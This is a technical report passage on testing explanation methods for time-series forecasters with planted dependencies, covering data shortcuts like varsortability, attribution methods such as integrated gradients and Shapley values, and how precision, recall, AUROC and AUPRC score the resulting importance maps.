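Generated data can contain clues that make the planted answer easy to guess. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, a pulse is two to five times as high as the basic scale of its series, so it may stand out. A rule that marks the most extreme values in each window might then score well without using the forecaster. Their comparison includes random guessing but not such a rule. The same concern led Adebayo and colleagues to compare saliency maps with edge detection.

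Classifiers can also find shortcuts. Baer warns about artefacts such as systematic differences between the classes in simple statistics. Suppose one class contains a pulse that adds 3 to each of 30 steps in a 100-step series, and the other contains an oscillation that averages zero. The pulse raises the average of its series by 0.9, so a classifier can separate the classes by their averages without locating the pulse.

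Subtracting each series' own average leaves the clue in place because it pushes the background of the pulse class 0.9 below zero at the other 70 steps, and a classifier can use any of those steps. If it does, a correct explanation would point outside the planted stretch and get a low score.

### Varsortability

The best-studied shortcut in generated data is the variance of the variables. Take a chain within one time step, where every noise term has variance 1:

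X = noise₁

Y = X + noise₂

Z = Y + noise₃

The variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable has the variation of the one before plus its own. Sorting by variance therefore gives the causal order. Regressing each variable on those before it and dropping the weights near zero then gives the links. For Z, the regression gives a weight of 0 on X and 1 on Y, which is correct.

Varsortability measures how well this works. It is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. All three paths in the chain (X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z) lead to higher variance, so its varsortability is 1. If Z were 0.5 × Y plus noise, its variance would be 1.5, which is lower than Y's, and varsortability would be 2/3. Standardising rescales every variable to variance 1, so all the paths become ties and varsortability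 is 0.5, which means that variance gives no hint of direction.

Ferdous and Gani audited their own linear benchmark, using nine networks with ten random draws each. Varsortability for links within a time step averaged 0.93. They compared DYNOTEARS with two simple controls that use the same regression, one sorting the variables by variance and one ordering them at random:

| Data | Varsortability | F1 of DYNOTEARS | F1 with variance order | F1 with random order |
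|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Standardised | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The simple sort came close to DYNOTEARS on raw data, but on standardised data DYNOTEARS was barely better than a random order. The random order scored as high as 0.79 because many links are lagged, so their direction is already known from the order in time. The shortcut could help with only one to three links per network.

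In a separate trial on raw data, the shortcut was stronger in larger networks. Sorting by variance scored between 0.55 and 0.70 with 4 series and between 0.92 and 0.98 with 32, because larger networks have longer paths along which variance can build up. A researcher who didn't standardise the data could mistake the higher scores for evidence that a method works well on large systems.

DYNOTEARS's score may have dropped because the method had relied on the shortcut, but *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) reports another explanation, from Ng and colleagues. Methods of this kind assume that every variable has equally strong noise. The raw chain met this assumption, but standardising changed the noise variances to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which may have made the method do worse. The audit cannot separate the two explanations, but under either one the score of 0.99 depended on the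 scales that the generator happened to produce.

High varsortability does not always help the variance sort, either. In the TimeGraph series with trends, the trends get steeper from one variable to the next, so varsortability is 1. But the variance sort scored only 0.14, because its linear regression could not handle the equations and trends.

When a forecaster sees only past values, every link runs from past to future, so the sorting shortcut matters less. Lohse and Wahl found that varsortability in randomly generated series averaged about 0.7 for links within a time step and only about 0.54 for lagged links.

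Scale can still distort an explanation if the penalty stays fixed. In the product example for the learned mask, the penalty λ₁ had to stay below 4.5 for the mask to keep both inputs. Dividing Y by 10 divides the squared errors by 100, so the limit falls to 0.045. A mask with an unchanged penalty may then drop both inputs, even though the dependency is the same. DYNOTEARS had a similar problem on a TimeGraph variant with very small values. At its default settings, it found no links in the raw data but scored 0.49 after the data were standardised.

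### Is sortability an artefact or an assumption?

Some real systems are sortable too, so standardising may not be the right remedy. Lohse and Wahl examined real data for which the causal order is known. In the Causal Chamber, a set of laboratory devices with known physical connections, varsortability was 0.9 or higher in all but one of 17 datasets. In four sets of river measurements it was between 0.07 and 0.43, so variance tended to fall downstream. They hypothesise that noise builds up inside the devices and that extreme flows have less effect where a river is wider.

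The scales in these datasets contain real information about causes, which standardising discards. But the relationship between variance and causal order reverses between datasets. Sorting variables from low to high variance would suit the laboratory devices but get the Danube, at 0.07, almost exactly backwards. A researcher needs a physical reason to expect one order or the other before using variance to infer causes.

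Kugler and colleagues argue that sortability could count as an assumption like any other. If variance always rises along the causal order, sorting the variables by variance recovers that order, and a researcher can state this assumption and defend it for a given application. Causal discovery already relies on other untestable assumptions, and Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason to accept those and dismiss this one.

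They also doubt that any benchmark can be neutral. One way to remove the variance pattern is to standardise each variable while generating the data. This confines the links to a narrower range of strengths, where some dependencies almost cancel out and become hard to detect. A small example of theirs shows how cancelling works:

X₂ = X₁ + noise₂

X₃ = 2 × X₁ − X₂ + noise₃

When X₁ and the noise terms all have variance 1, X₂ directly causes X₃ but is uncorrelated with it, because the direct effect cancels the correlation X₁ creates between them. A method that only checks the correlation of each pair would miss the link. A benchmark with more near-cancellations favours different methods, so removing one bias can introduce another.

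Standardising also leaves other clues. Researchers can sort variables by the share of each one's variance that the other variables explain, which rescaling does not change. In the chain from X to Y to Z, these shares are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.67, so two of the three paths still run from a lower share to a higher one. For a planted test, reporting scores on both raw and standardised data, together with the varsortability, is most informative. The standardised score should carry more weight unless the reader has a reason to trust the variables' scales, in which case they can use the raw score.

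### Checklist

1. Start with a linear system that any working method should solve, then change one property at a time.
2. Give every driving series fresh randomness, and check how strongly its value at the planted lag correlates with its values at other lags.
3. Run the equations for longer than needed, look for values that grow without limit, and discard the start.
4. Remove each planted input in turn, retrain, and confirm that the forecast error rises.
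5. Include an irrelevant series, an indirect cause and a noisy copy, and record how noisy the copy is.
6. Score simple rules that ignore the forecaster, such as picking the series with the highest variance or the most extreme values.
7. Report results on raw and standardised data, and add the varsortability if any links fall within a time step.
8. Fix the equations and the ground truth before looking at any explanation.

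## Getting a list of series and lags out of a model

The learned binary mask that Kurochkin used is one of several ways to get an importance map from a forecaster. Each method defines importance differently, so two methods can give different maps for the same forecaster without either being wrong.

In the formulas below, x is the input window, f(x) is the forecast, and x(i, l) is the value of series i at lag l.

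### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with a neutral value r, the baseline, and measures how far the forecast moves:

importance of (i, l) = |f(x) − f(x with r in place of x(i, l))|

This method needs only the forecaster's outputs, so it works on any model. It takes one extra forecast per input, which means 40 for the small example and 1,620 for Kurochkin's nonlinear system.

Changing inputs one at a time underestimates their importance when one can stand in for another. Suppose a forecaster receives A and an exact copy of A, and outputs the larger of the two. If both are 1 and the baseline is 0, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) confirmed this underestimation with a planted example in *TempShap*.

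### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the forecast changes when an input changes by a tiny amount:

importance of (i, l) = |∂f(x) / ∂x(i, l)|

This method takes very little computation because software can compute the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network. But a gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes in the current window. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

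Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual window:

importance of (i, l) = (x(i, l) − r) × (average of ∂f/∂x(i, l) along the line)

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the importance is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1. The importances of all the inputs add up to the forecast minus the model's output at the baseline. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations and, unlike occlusion, needs access to the network's internals.

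### Shapley values

The calculation of Shapley values starts with every input at its baseline and restores the real values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the forecast when it enters, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

value of (i, l) = average over orders of [f(with (i, l) and all earlier inputs) − f(with all earlier inputs)]

In the example with the copy, whichever input enters first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input enters first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

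Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the same total but can divide it differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because they add the inputs one at a time and the output stays at zero until both are added. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. In a planted test, however, both inputs are in the equation, so the Shapley values match the ground truth better in this window.

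There are usually far too many orders to try them all, so Zhao and colleagues sample them at random. Their climate dataset has 14 series and 24 lags, which makes 336 inputs, so each order takes 337 forecasts. They build their maps from 32 random orders and the reverse of each, which takes about 21,600 forecasts per window. For a linear forecaster, a single order and its reverse give the exact answer.

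Their version divides the accuracy of the forecast among the inputs, rather than the forecast itself. An input gets positive credit if it reduces the squared error and negative credit if it increases it. They average the absolute values of these credits over many windows, so inputs that make the forecast worse also count as important.

Researchers can also compute Shapley values for the generating equations, so that the ground truth includes the size of each input's contribution as well as the list of inputs. Hertel and colleagues did this for their artificial load data. The explanation of their forecaster was close to this ground truth, except that it gave the month too little importance. In the equations, the load follows a wave over the months, and this wave was much flatter in the explanation.

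### A product with both inputs at zero

If a forecaster has learned y = a × b perfectly, and a and b are both zero in a window, both gradients are zero, because the gradient for a is b and the gradient for b is a. Occluding either input also gives zero, because replacing it with any baseline value r gives r × 0. The forecast changes only if both inputs change together.

The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If the baseline is zero, it is identical to the window, so both inputs get zero. If the baseline is 1 for each input, the output falls from 1 to 0 along the line from the baseline to the window. At a fraction s of the way, both inputs are 1 − s, so the gradient for a is also 1 − s, which averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 0 − 1, gives −0.5. The same calculation for b also gives −0.5.

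Shapley values agree. Whichever input enters first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the other changes nothing, so each averages −0.5.

The next table adds the window from the earlier example, with a = 2 and b = −1.5. Each cell gives the result for a and then for b, with signs:

| Method | Inputs 0 and 0, baseline 0 | Inputs 0 and 0, baseline 1 | Inputs 2 and −1.5, baseline 0 | Inputs 2 and −1.5, baseline 1 |
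|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.5, 2 | −1.5, 2 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −3, −3 | −1.5, −5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −1.5 | −0.25, −3.75 |
| Shapley values | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −1.5 | −0.25, −3.75 |

In the last column, integrated gradients and Shapley values assign b 15 times as much importance as a, although the two have the same role in the equation. With a baseline of zero, a and b get equal importance. A researcher who kept only inputs with at least half the highest importance would report both dependencies with the zero baseline, but only b from the last column.

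Averaging absolute gradients over many windows solves much of the problem, because inputs are rarely exactly zero in random data. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, the average absolute gradient for a is about 0.8, but the average signed gradient is zero because b is negative as often as it is positive. Explaining one "typical" window, with both series at their average of zero, would also miss both dependencies.

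### Choosing the baseline

A baseline stands for the absence of an input. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, but a temperature or an electricity load has no obvious equivalent.

Integrated gradients typically use a baseline of zero on time series, according to Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) in *TIMING*. Zero is also the default in some widely used software, including Captum, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025). On raw load data, zero would mean a blackout. On standardised data, it is the average of the series, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues use. In both cases, the method multiplies the gradients by the input's value, so an input of zero gets no importance.

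A constant replacement can create windows unlike anything in the training data. In a smooth series, one value set to the average looks like a sudden spike, and the forecaster's response to a spike may have little to do with how it uses ordinary data. *GRAIL* (2026) criticises most time-series explainers for filling gaps with fixed, unrealistic values, and instead generates replacements that fit the rest of the window. Integrated gradients have a related problem. Jang and colleagues point out that a zero baseline shrinks the whole window at once, which keeps the relationships between time steps intact and may produce windows unlike those the model was trained on. Their method keeps randomly chosen inputs at their real values and shrinks the rest in segments.

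Replacements that look more realistic may remove too little. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the user replace a value with either the average of the whole series or the average of the neighbouring values. Suppose series A has variance 1 and each value is 0.95 times the last one plus noise. Replacing a value with the overall average typically changes it by 1, but replacing it with the average of its two neighbours changes it by only about 0.23. For a linear forecaster, the importance from occlusion would shrink by the same factor. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that zeros and averages can distort the shape of a series, while blurred replacements can stay so close to the original that they still contain the information they should remove.

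Many Shapley tools take their replacement values from a set of real windows, called the background set. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) took one sample from each of four datasets, changed the background set ten times and compared the importance maps. The maps from KernelSHAP, a general-purpose tool, changed most. Those from their own method stayed similar, partly because it combines related series and stretches of time into groups. This grouping is a disadvantage in a planted test, because credit for a whole group does not identify an exact lag.

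On generated data, an experimenter can run the same explanation method with several baselines and measure how much precision and recall change. Independent driving series are a good starting point, because the average of such a series is an ordinary value at any time step.

### Dynamic masks

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, changed what happens to the inputs that a mask removes. In the masks of Ho and colleagues and of Kurochkin, a removed input becomes zero. A dynamic mask replaces it with a local average:

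masked value = m × x(i, l) + (1 − m) × (average of series i around lag l)

Here m is the mask entry, between 0 and 1. Another version blurs the series, more strongly as m gets closer to 0.

The user chooses what fraction of the inputs to keep, and the method minimises this loss:

loss = (forecast with mask − original forecast)² + λ₁ × (distance from the target) + λ₂ × (jumps between neighbouring time steps)

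If the mask should keep 5% of the 40 inputs in the small example, the target is a list of 38 zeros and two ones. The method sorts the mask's entries from lowest to highest, and the penalty is the sum of their squared differences from this list. The penalty therefore controls how many inputs the mask keeps but not which ones, and pushes the entries towards 0 or 1.

Choosing 5% because the equation has two planted inputs would use part of the answer that the method is supposed to find. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest trying different fractions and taking the smallest one that keeps the change in the forecast below a set limit, which requires no ground truth.

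The penalty on jumps suits data in which an input matters for a long stretch, but it discourages marking single planted lags. In the middle of the window, a single marked lag adds two jumps, one up and one down, as many as a run of ten marked lags. Setting λ₂ to zero removes the penalty.

Like the learned binary mask, a dynamic mask for a single window can miss a real dependency. If a and b are both zero in the product example, keeping either one holds the forecast at zero, so the smallest sufficient mask marks only one of them.

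Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the dynamic mask on a hand-written function and on a recurrent network trained on generated data. In the generated data, a hidden state determined which of two series set the label at each step, and a third series never affected it, so one-third of the inputs were important. The mask marked 32% of the inputs as important, and integrated gradients marked 87%. Averaged over many cut-offs, the mask's precision was 0.88 and its recall was 0.70, compared with 0.56 and 0.78 for integrated gradients. The important inputs affected the label at the same time step, so the test shows little about how well either method finds long lags.

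Lu and colleagues search, without gradients, for the mask that changes the model's output most when the inputs it marks are replaced. The mask marks runs of consecutive time steps. Like the mask of Ho and colleagues, it might mark only one factor of a product.

### Attention weights

Some forecasters contain attention layers, which calculate a weight for each series or time step while making the forecast. The layer gives each item k a score s(k) and converts the scores into weights:

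weight of item k = exp(s(k)) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all items)

It then passes on the weighted average of the items. Reading the weights as importances requires no baseline and no extra calculation.

Attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they cannot show that an effect is negative or that no input matters. With five series, equal weights are 0.2 each, even if none of the series matters. The weights often apply to summaries from a recurrent network rather than to the inputs themselves, so a high weight on a recent step may reflect much earlier values. Crabbé and van der Schaar also cite evidence that a model's attention weights can change substantially without affecting its predictions.

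Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, compared the weights of four forecasters with planted dependencies. The forecasters date from 2017 to 2019, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the ten datasets:

| Dataset | How the series arise |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each series is a constant plus noise |
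| 2 | Each depends on its own values at lags 3 and 7 |
| 3 | Each depends on its own values at lags 3, 7 and 9, through a curve that flattens out (tanh) |
| 4 | Two series drive each other at lags 2, 5 and 9 |
| 5 | The first series drives itself and all the others |
| 6 | The same links as Dataset 5, with the tanh curve |
| 7 | A mixture of own past values, other series and constants |
| 8 | The first series decides which of two sets of equations applies |
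| 9 | Ising model: 100 spins on a grid, each influenced by its neighbours |
| 10 | Two series follow a logistic map, and a third averages their past values |

The caption of the article's dataset table and one passage in its text swap the numbers of the last two datasets. The results, the figure captions and the equations in the table use the numbering given here.

Each series had 20,000 time steps, and the forecasting models took windows of ten steps as input. IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network that stores information about each series separately, identified the right series in most datasets. In Dataset 2, each of the five series depends only on itself, but seq2graph gave all of them average weights between 0.18 and 0.22. DA-RNN was one of the more accurate forecasters, yet its weights were also nearly even in Dataset 5, where only the first series matters. TCDF, which uses convolutions, found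 no false links between series in Dataset 2, but it found a dependency for the last series in only 10% of runs.

The lags were even less reliable. The weights of all three recurrent models were biased towards one end of the window, regardless of where the planted lags were. Barić and colleagues suspect that the recurrent layers cause this. TCDF usually reported a single lag for each dependency, and that lag was almost always wrong.

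The logistic map in Dataset 10 has this form for the first series:

X(t) = r × X(t − 3) × (1 − X(t − 3))

With r = 1.5, the series settles at (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or 1/3. IMV-LSTM made almost perfect forecasts in this case, but its importance map was completely wrong. Near r = 3.57, where the logistic map becomes chaotic, the importance map was correct for the two logistic series but still wrong for the series that averages them. Barić and colleagues conclude that a model does not need to learn the real mechanism when the data are too easy to predict.

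The wrong map at r = 1.5 is weak evidence against attention weights. Once every series stays at 1/3, a model can forecast perfectly from any input, so the planted dependencies cannot be identified from the data. The lags are ambiguous even in the chaotic version because the equations contain no noise. The value at lag 6 determines the value at lag 3 exactly, so a model could use either.

### Coefficients as the explanation

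Two of the benchmark's authors later designed a forecaster called DCIts that avoids attention weights. Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, make each forecast a sum over all series and lags:

forecast of series n = sum over i and l of F(n, i, l) × C(n, i, l) × x(i, l)

F is a selection mask with entries between 0 and 1, and C contains coefficients that can be positive or negative. If the mask entry is 0.99, the coefficient is −0.72 and the input is 2, that input adds about −1.43 to the forecast. The standard version can also add a constant. Two networks recalculate F and C for each window, so the coefficients can change over time. The product F × C is the explanation, and no separate step is needed to extract it because the model already uses it to compute the forecast.

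Barić and Horvatić trained the model five times from different starting values and kept a coefficient only if its average was more than 1.95 times its standard deviation across the runs. This filter removes results that vary by chance but keeps a mistake that occurs in every run. It can also keep tiny coefficients, such as 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0004, so a list of dependencies may also need a minimum coefficient size.

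The recovered coefficients were mostly close to the planted ones:

| Dataset | Dependency | Planted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Third series on itself, lag 3 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 4 | First series on the second, lag 5 | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| 5 | Fourth series on the first, lag 4 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 7 | Second series on the first, lag 2 | −1 | −0.94 |
| 8 | Second series on the first, lag 5, in one of two states | 0.8 | 0.796 |

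An extended version adds powers of each input, such as squares and cubes. On a system with linear and cubic terms, it estimated a known coefficient of −2.75 as −2.749 and correctly found no squared terms.

Barić and Horvatić report one clear failure, in the first series of Dataset 8, which alternates between levels of 0.2 and 0.7. DCIts found the lower level but did not detect the shift to the higher one. It gave the series' previous value a coefficient of 0.49, although the equation contains no such dependency. Each level lasts for a while, so the previous value helps predict the next one, and the coefficient may describe the forecaster correctly.

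The coefficients can also leave out a real influence. In Dataset 8, the value of the first series at lag 5 determines which of two equations applies to the third series. The third series therefore depends on that value, but neither equation multiplies it by a coefficient. The benchmark's list of true coefficients also omits this dependency, so a method gets no credit for finding it.

Products are another weak point, because the extended version has no terms that multiply two different inputs. The networks could in principle produce a × b by setting the coefficient of a to b, or the coefficient of b to a. Both solutions make the same forecast, but the first lists only a and the second only b. In the first case, if b averages zero, a researcher who averages the signed coefficient of a over many windows will also get about zero and may miss the dependency. Barić and Horvatić did not test such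 products, and apart from the Ising model, the benchmark has no equation that multiplies or divides two series.

The researchers also tested their own model on a benchmark they helped to write. They changed Dataset 8 for the new study so that the switching happens in the first series, and they report an error of 0.026 for DCIts and 0.258 for IMV-LSTM on this dataset. The IMV-LSTM figure is the same as in the 2021 article, which used the old equations, so the tenfold difference may partly come from comparing different data.

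## Scoring the reported dependencies

Precision and recall depend on what counts as a match, so two researchers can score the same importance map against the same ground truth and get different results. It is best to fix the matching rules before seeing the map, because an experimenter who sets them afterward can easily pick the ones that give the highest scores.

### What counts as a match

Suppose the input window covers 20 lags of six series, A to E and the target Y. This gives 120 candidate pairs. The equation for Y contains six of them, and the explanation method also reports six:

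- Planted: (A, 3), (A, 8), (B, 5), (C, 2), (D, 12), (Y, 1)
- Reported: (A, 3), (B, 5), (Y, 1), (C, 3), (D, 6), (E, 4)

Three reported pairs are exactly right. The pair (C, 3) is one step off, and (D, 6) and (E, 4) are false. The scores depend on the rule:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Right series, exact lag | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Right series, lag within one step | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
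| Right series, any lag | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Exact lag, leaving out Y's own past | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Lag within one step, leaving out Y's own past | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Ignoring the lags is reasonable if an engineer only wants to know which sensors matter. But it hides the missed dependency on A at lag 8 and counts (D, 6) as correct, even though its lag is off by six steps.

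The answer key should also match what a method can report. Ferdous and Gani scored every method on series and lags together, including CD-NOD, which looks only for links within a time step. Its recall was 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to this mismatch. The mismatch can't fully explain the low recall, because one to three of the four to eight links in each network lie within a time step. Finding all of those would give a recall of at least 1/8, or about 0.13.

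Accepting a nearby lag makes sense when the driving series changes slowly, because neighbouring lags are then hard to tell apart. But in a series of independent random numbers, a nearby lag is wrong. An experimenter could therefore accept only lags whose values have a correlation of at least 0.9 with those at the planted lag. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, this allows an error of two steps.

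A lag tolerance requires a rule that each planted pair can match only one reported pair. Otherwise, a method that reports C at lags 1, 2 and 3 gets three hits for one dependency. A tolerance also makes chance matches more likely. In the example, 6 of the 120 cells count as correct under the exact rule, but 17 do if the lag may be off by one step.

Tests that plant a whole stretch of time steps penalize small timing errors less. Lu and colleagues note that their search often finds a stretch of the right length in the right series, but a few steps out of place. If a ten-step stretch is two steps out of place, precision and recall are still 0.8, whereas a single lag that is one step off scores zero under the exact rule.

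Many series depend strongly on their own last value, and counting this dependence raises the score because it is easy to find. If the question is which series influence each other, the experimenter should exclude the target's own past from the scoring but keep it in the input window, because the forecaster still needs it.

### When a method reports nothing

Precision is undefined when a method reports no dependencies for a target (see the discussion of Kurochkin's zeros). One solution is to add up the correct pairs over all target series and divide by the total number of reported pairs. If a method reports four pairs for one target, three of them correct, and none for another, its pooled precision is 3/4. The dependencies it missed for the second target still lower its pooled recall.

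The F1 score avoids the problem when written in this form:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (reported pairs + planted pairs)

An empty list then scores 0 if the equation contains at least one planted pair. For a pure-noise target, an empty list is the correct answer and recall is undefined, so the number of false pairs is the most useful figure.

An empty list of links should also mean that the method ran and found none. Six of the eight methods in Ferdous and Gani's benchmark cannot handle missing values, so on data with gaps the benchmark's software records them as skipped rather than as having found no links.

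### Scores that need no cut-off

Most importance maps contain graded values, so precision and recall also depend on the cut-off. Four common scores avoid choosing one. In the 40-cell example from the start of the report, where Y depends on A at lag 3 and B at lag 5, suppose the map gives 1 to (A, 3), 0.6 to (C, 1), 0.4 to (B, 5) and 0 to everything else:

| Cut-off | Reported pairs | Precision | Recall |
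|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.4 | (A, 3), (C, 1), (B, 5) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | (A, 3), (C, 1) | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6, up to 1 | (A, 3) | 1 | 0.5 |

The area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR) average these columns over all cut-offs from 0 to 1:

AUP = ∫ precision(cut-off) d(cut-off) = 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.77

AUR = ∫ recall(cut-off) d(cut-off) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

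The other two scores use only the ranking of the cells. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is usually computed by going down the ranking, noting the precision each time a planted cell appears, and averaging these values. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the share of all pairings of a planted with an unplanted cell in which the planted cell has the higher importance, with ties counting as half:

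AUPRC = (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83

AUROC = (38 + 37) ÷ (2 × 38) = 0.99

AUP and AUR depend on the size of the importances as well as their order. Squaring every value in the map leaves the ranking unchanged but raises AUP to 0.85 and lowers AUR to 0.58. AUR is the average importance of the planted cells, which was (1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7 before squaring.

This matters for a widely used test by Crabbé and van der Schaar. They wrote a function that outputs sums of squares of 125 of its 2,500 inputs, so they knew exactly which inputs it used. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all had an AUP of 0.99 or 1 but an AUR of only 0.14. The dynamic mask had an AUR of 0.58 or 0.68, depending on how the inputs were arranged. Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that the mask identifies many more of the important inputs.

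The other methods can have a low AUR even if they find every relevant input. With a baseline of zero, occlusion gives each of the 125 relevant inputs its squared value as importance and gives all others exactly zero, so a cut-off just above zero would find all 125 without error. The largest of 125 squared random values is typically seven or eight times the average, so after the map is rescaled to a maximum of 1, the average importance of these inputs is only about 0.13. The mask scores higher because it pushes its values towards 0 or 1.

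Lu and colleagues reused this type of test with a mask of only zeros and ones, for which AUR is the same as ordinary recall. Their mask's AUR of about 0.8 and occlusion's AUR of 0.14 therefore measure different things.

### Why AUROC flatters a method when few pairs are planted

In Kurochkin's test, six of the 1,620 cells in the window were correct for X5. Suppose a method ranks 50 false cells above all six. A user who reads the top 50 entries would find nothing true. The AUROC is nevertheless 0.97, because each planted cell still ranks above 1,564 of the 1,614 unplanted ones. The AUPRC is 0.06:

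AUROC = 1 − 50/1,614 = 0.97

AUPRC = (1/51 + 2/52 + 3/53 + 4/54 + 5/55 + 6/56) ÷ 6 = 0.06

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people misread specificity, the share of unplanted cells that a method leaves out, on such data. Here it is still 97% after 50 false reports, but only because there are so many unplanted cells. The problem is much smaller when planted cells are common. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's test with a hidden state, a third of the inputs mattered, and integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.91 and an AUPRC of 0.79.

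McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that AUPRC is generally better for rare positives. They show how closely the two are related. For each planted cell, let F be the share of unplanted cells ranked above it, and S the share of all cells ranked at least as high. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (share of unplanted cells) × average of (F ÷ S)

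Dividing by S gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where S is small. If only one of the 1,620 cells is planted, moving it from rank 2 to rank 1 raises the AUPRC from 0.5 to 1, while moving it from rank 101 to rank 100 raises it by only 0.0001. The AUROC rises by 0.0006 in both cases. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are.

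By that standard, AUPRC suits most planted tests, because people read an explanation starting with the highest-ranked entries. AUROC is informative if the map is used only to narrow 1,620 candidates to 100 for closer study.

AUPRC also has drawbacks. A random ranking always has an AUROC of about 0.5, but its AUPRC depends on the number of planted cells. In the X5 example it averages about 0.008, so a score of 0.06 is poor but well above chance. The same score would mean something different in a window with more or fewer planted cells. McDermott and colleagues also show that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. Ranking the cells of all target series together may therefore favour methods that do well on targets with many planted pairs. Computing the AUPRC for each target and then averaging gives every target the same weight.

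### The benchmark of Ismail and colleagues

Many later tests of time-series explanations build on *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020). The paper's models and explanation methods are now old, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" generated 70 datasets for classifiers, each with 50 series and 50 time steps. The background came from one of seven processes, such as independent random numbers or noisy waves. Most datasets had 1 added to a block of cells in one class and subtracted in the other. The block could be large or small, fixed or moving, and limited to a few time steps or a few series. The paper trained two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a Transformer (a network built on attention layers), and compared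 ten explanation methods against a baseline of random importances.

To score a map, they marked the cells with the highest importance until these held a set share of the total, and repeated this for shares from 0 to 100%. They weighted precision and recall by importance:

weighted precision = importance of marked cells that are informative ÷ importance of all marked cells

weighted recall = importance of marked cells that are informative ÷ importance of all informative cells

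In the 40-cell example, marking the top two cells gives a weighted precision of 1/1.6, or 0.63, and a weighted recall of 1/1.4, or 0.71. Both would be 0.5 if every cell counted equally. The weighting has a serious flaw. If the map gave (B, 5) zero importance, that cell would add nothing to the denominator, and weighted recall would be 1 even though the method had missed half of the planted pairs.

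Ismail and colleagues found that the type of network affected precision and recall more than the explanation method did. Many methods were hardly better than importance scores assigned at random, especially on a standard recurrent network. The methods usually highlighted the right time steps but marked almost every series at those steps as important.

The models were more than 95% accurate, but they could have reached that accuracy without using every informative cell. In the datasets with large blocks, more than 875 of the 2,500 cells were informative. With independent random noise of variance 1, a classifier that averages just ten of them is right 99.9% of the time. A perfect explanation of that classifier would mark only those ten cells, so its unweighted recall would be about 0.01. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative cells. They also replaced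 the cells each method marked with fresh background noise and measured the drop in accuracy. The methods that caused the steepest drops mostly had the lowest precision and recall. This may be because a few cells were enough for the model, so the explanations could be right despite their low scores.

They also proposed a remedy, temporal saliency rescaling. It blanks out one time step at a time and measures how much the whole importance map changes. For the steps where the map changes most, it also blanks out each series in turn and measures the change, then multiplies the two changes to get the importance of a cell. For gradients on a TCN, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 on a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 on a moving one. Producing one rescaled map for a window of this size can require up to 2,550 importance maps.

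### What later studies changed

Crabbé and van der Schaar counted cells without weighting them, so recall now falls when a method assigns no importance to a planted input. They kept the cases with few important series or few important time steps but replaced the trained network with the hand-written function. Lu and colleagues added arrangements with 250 important inputs in mixed or random places.

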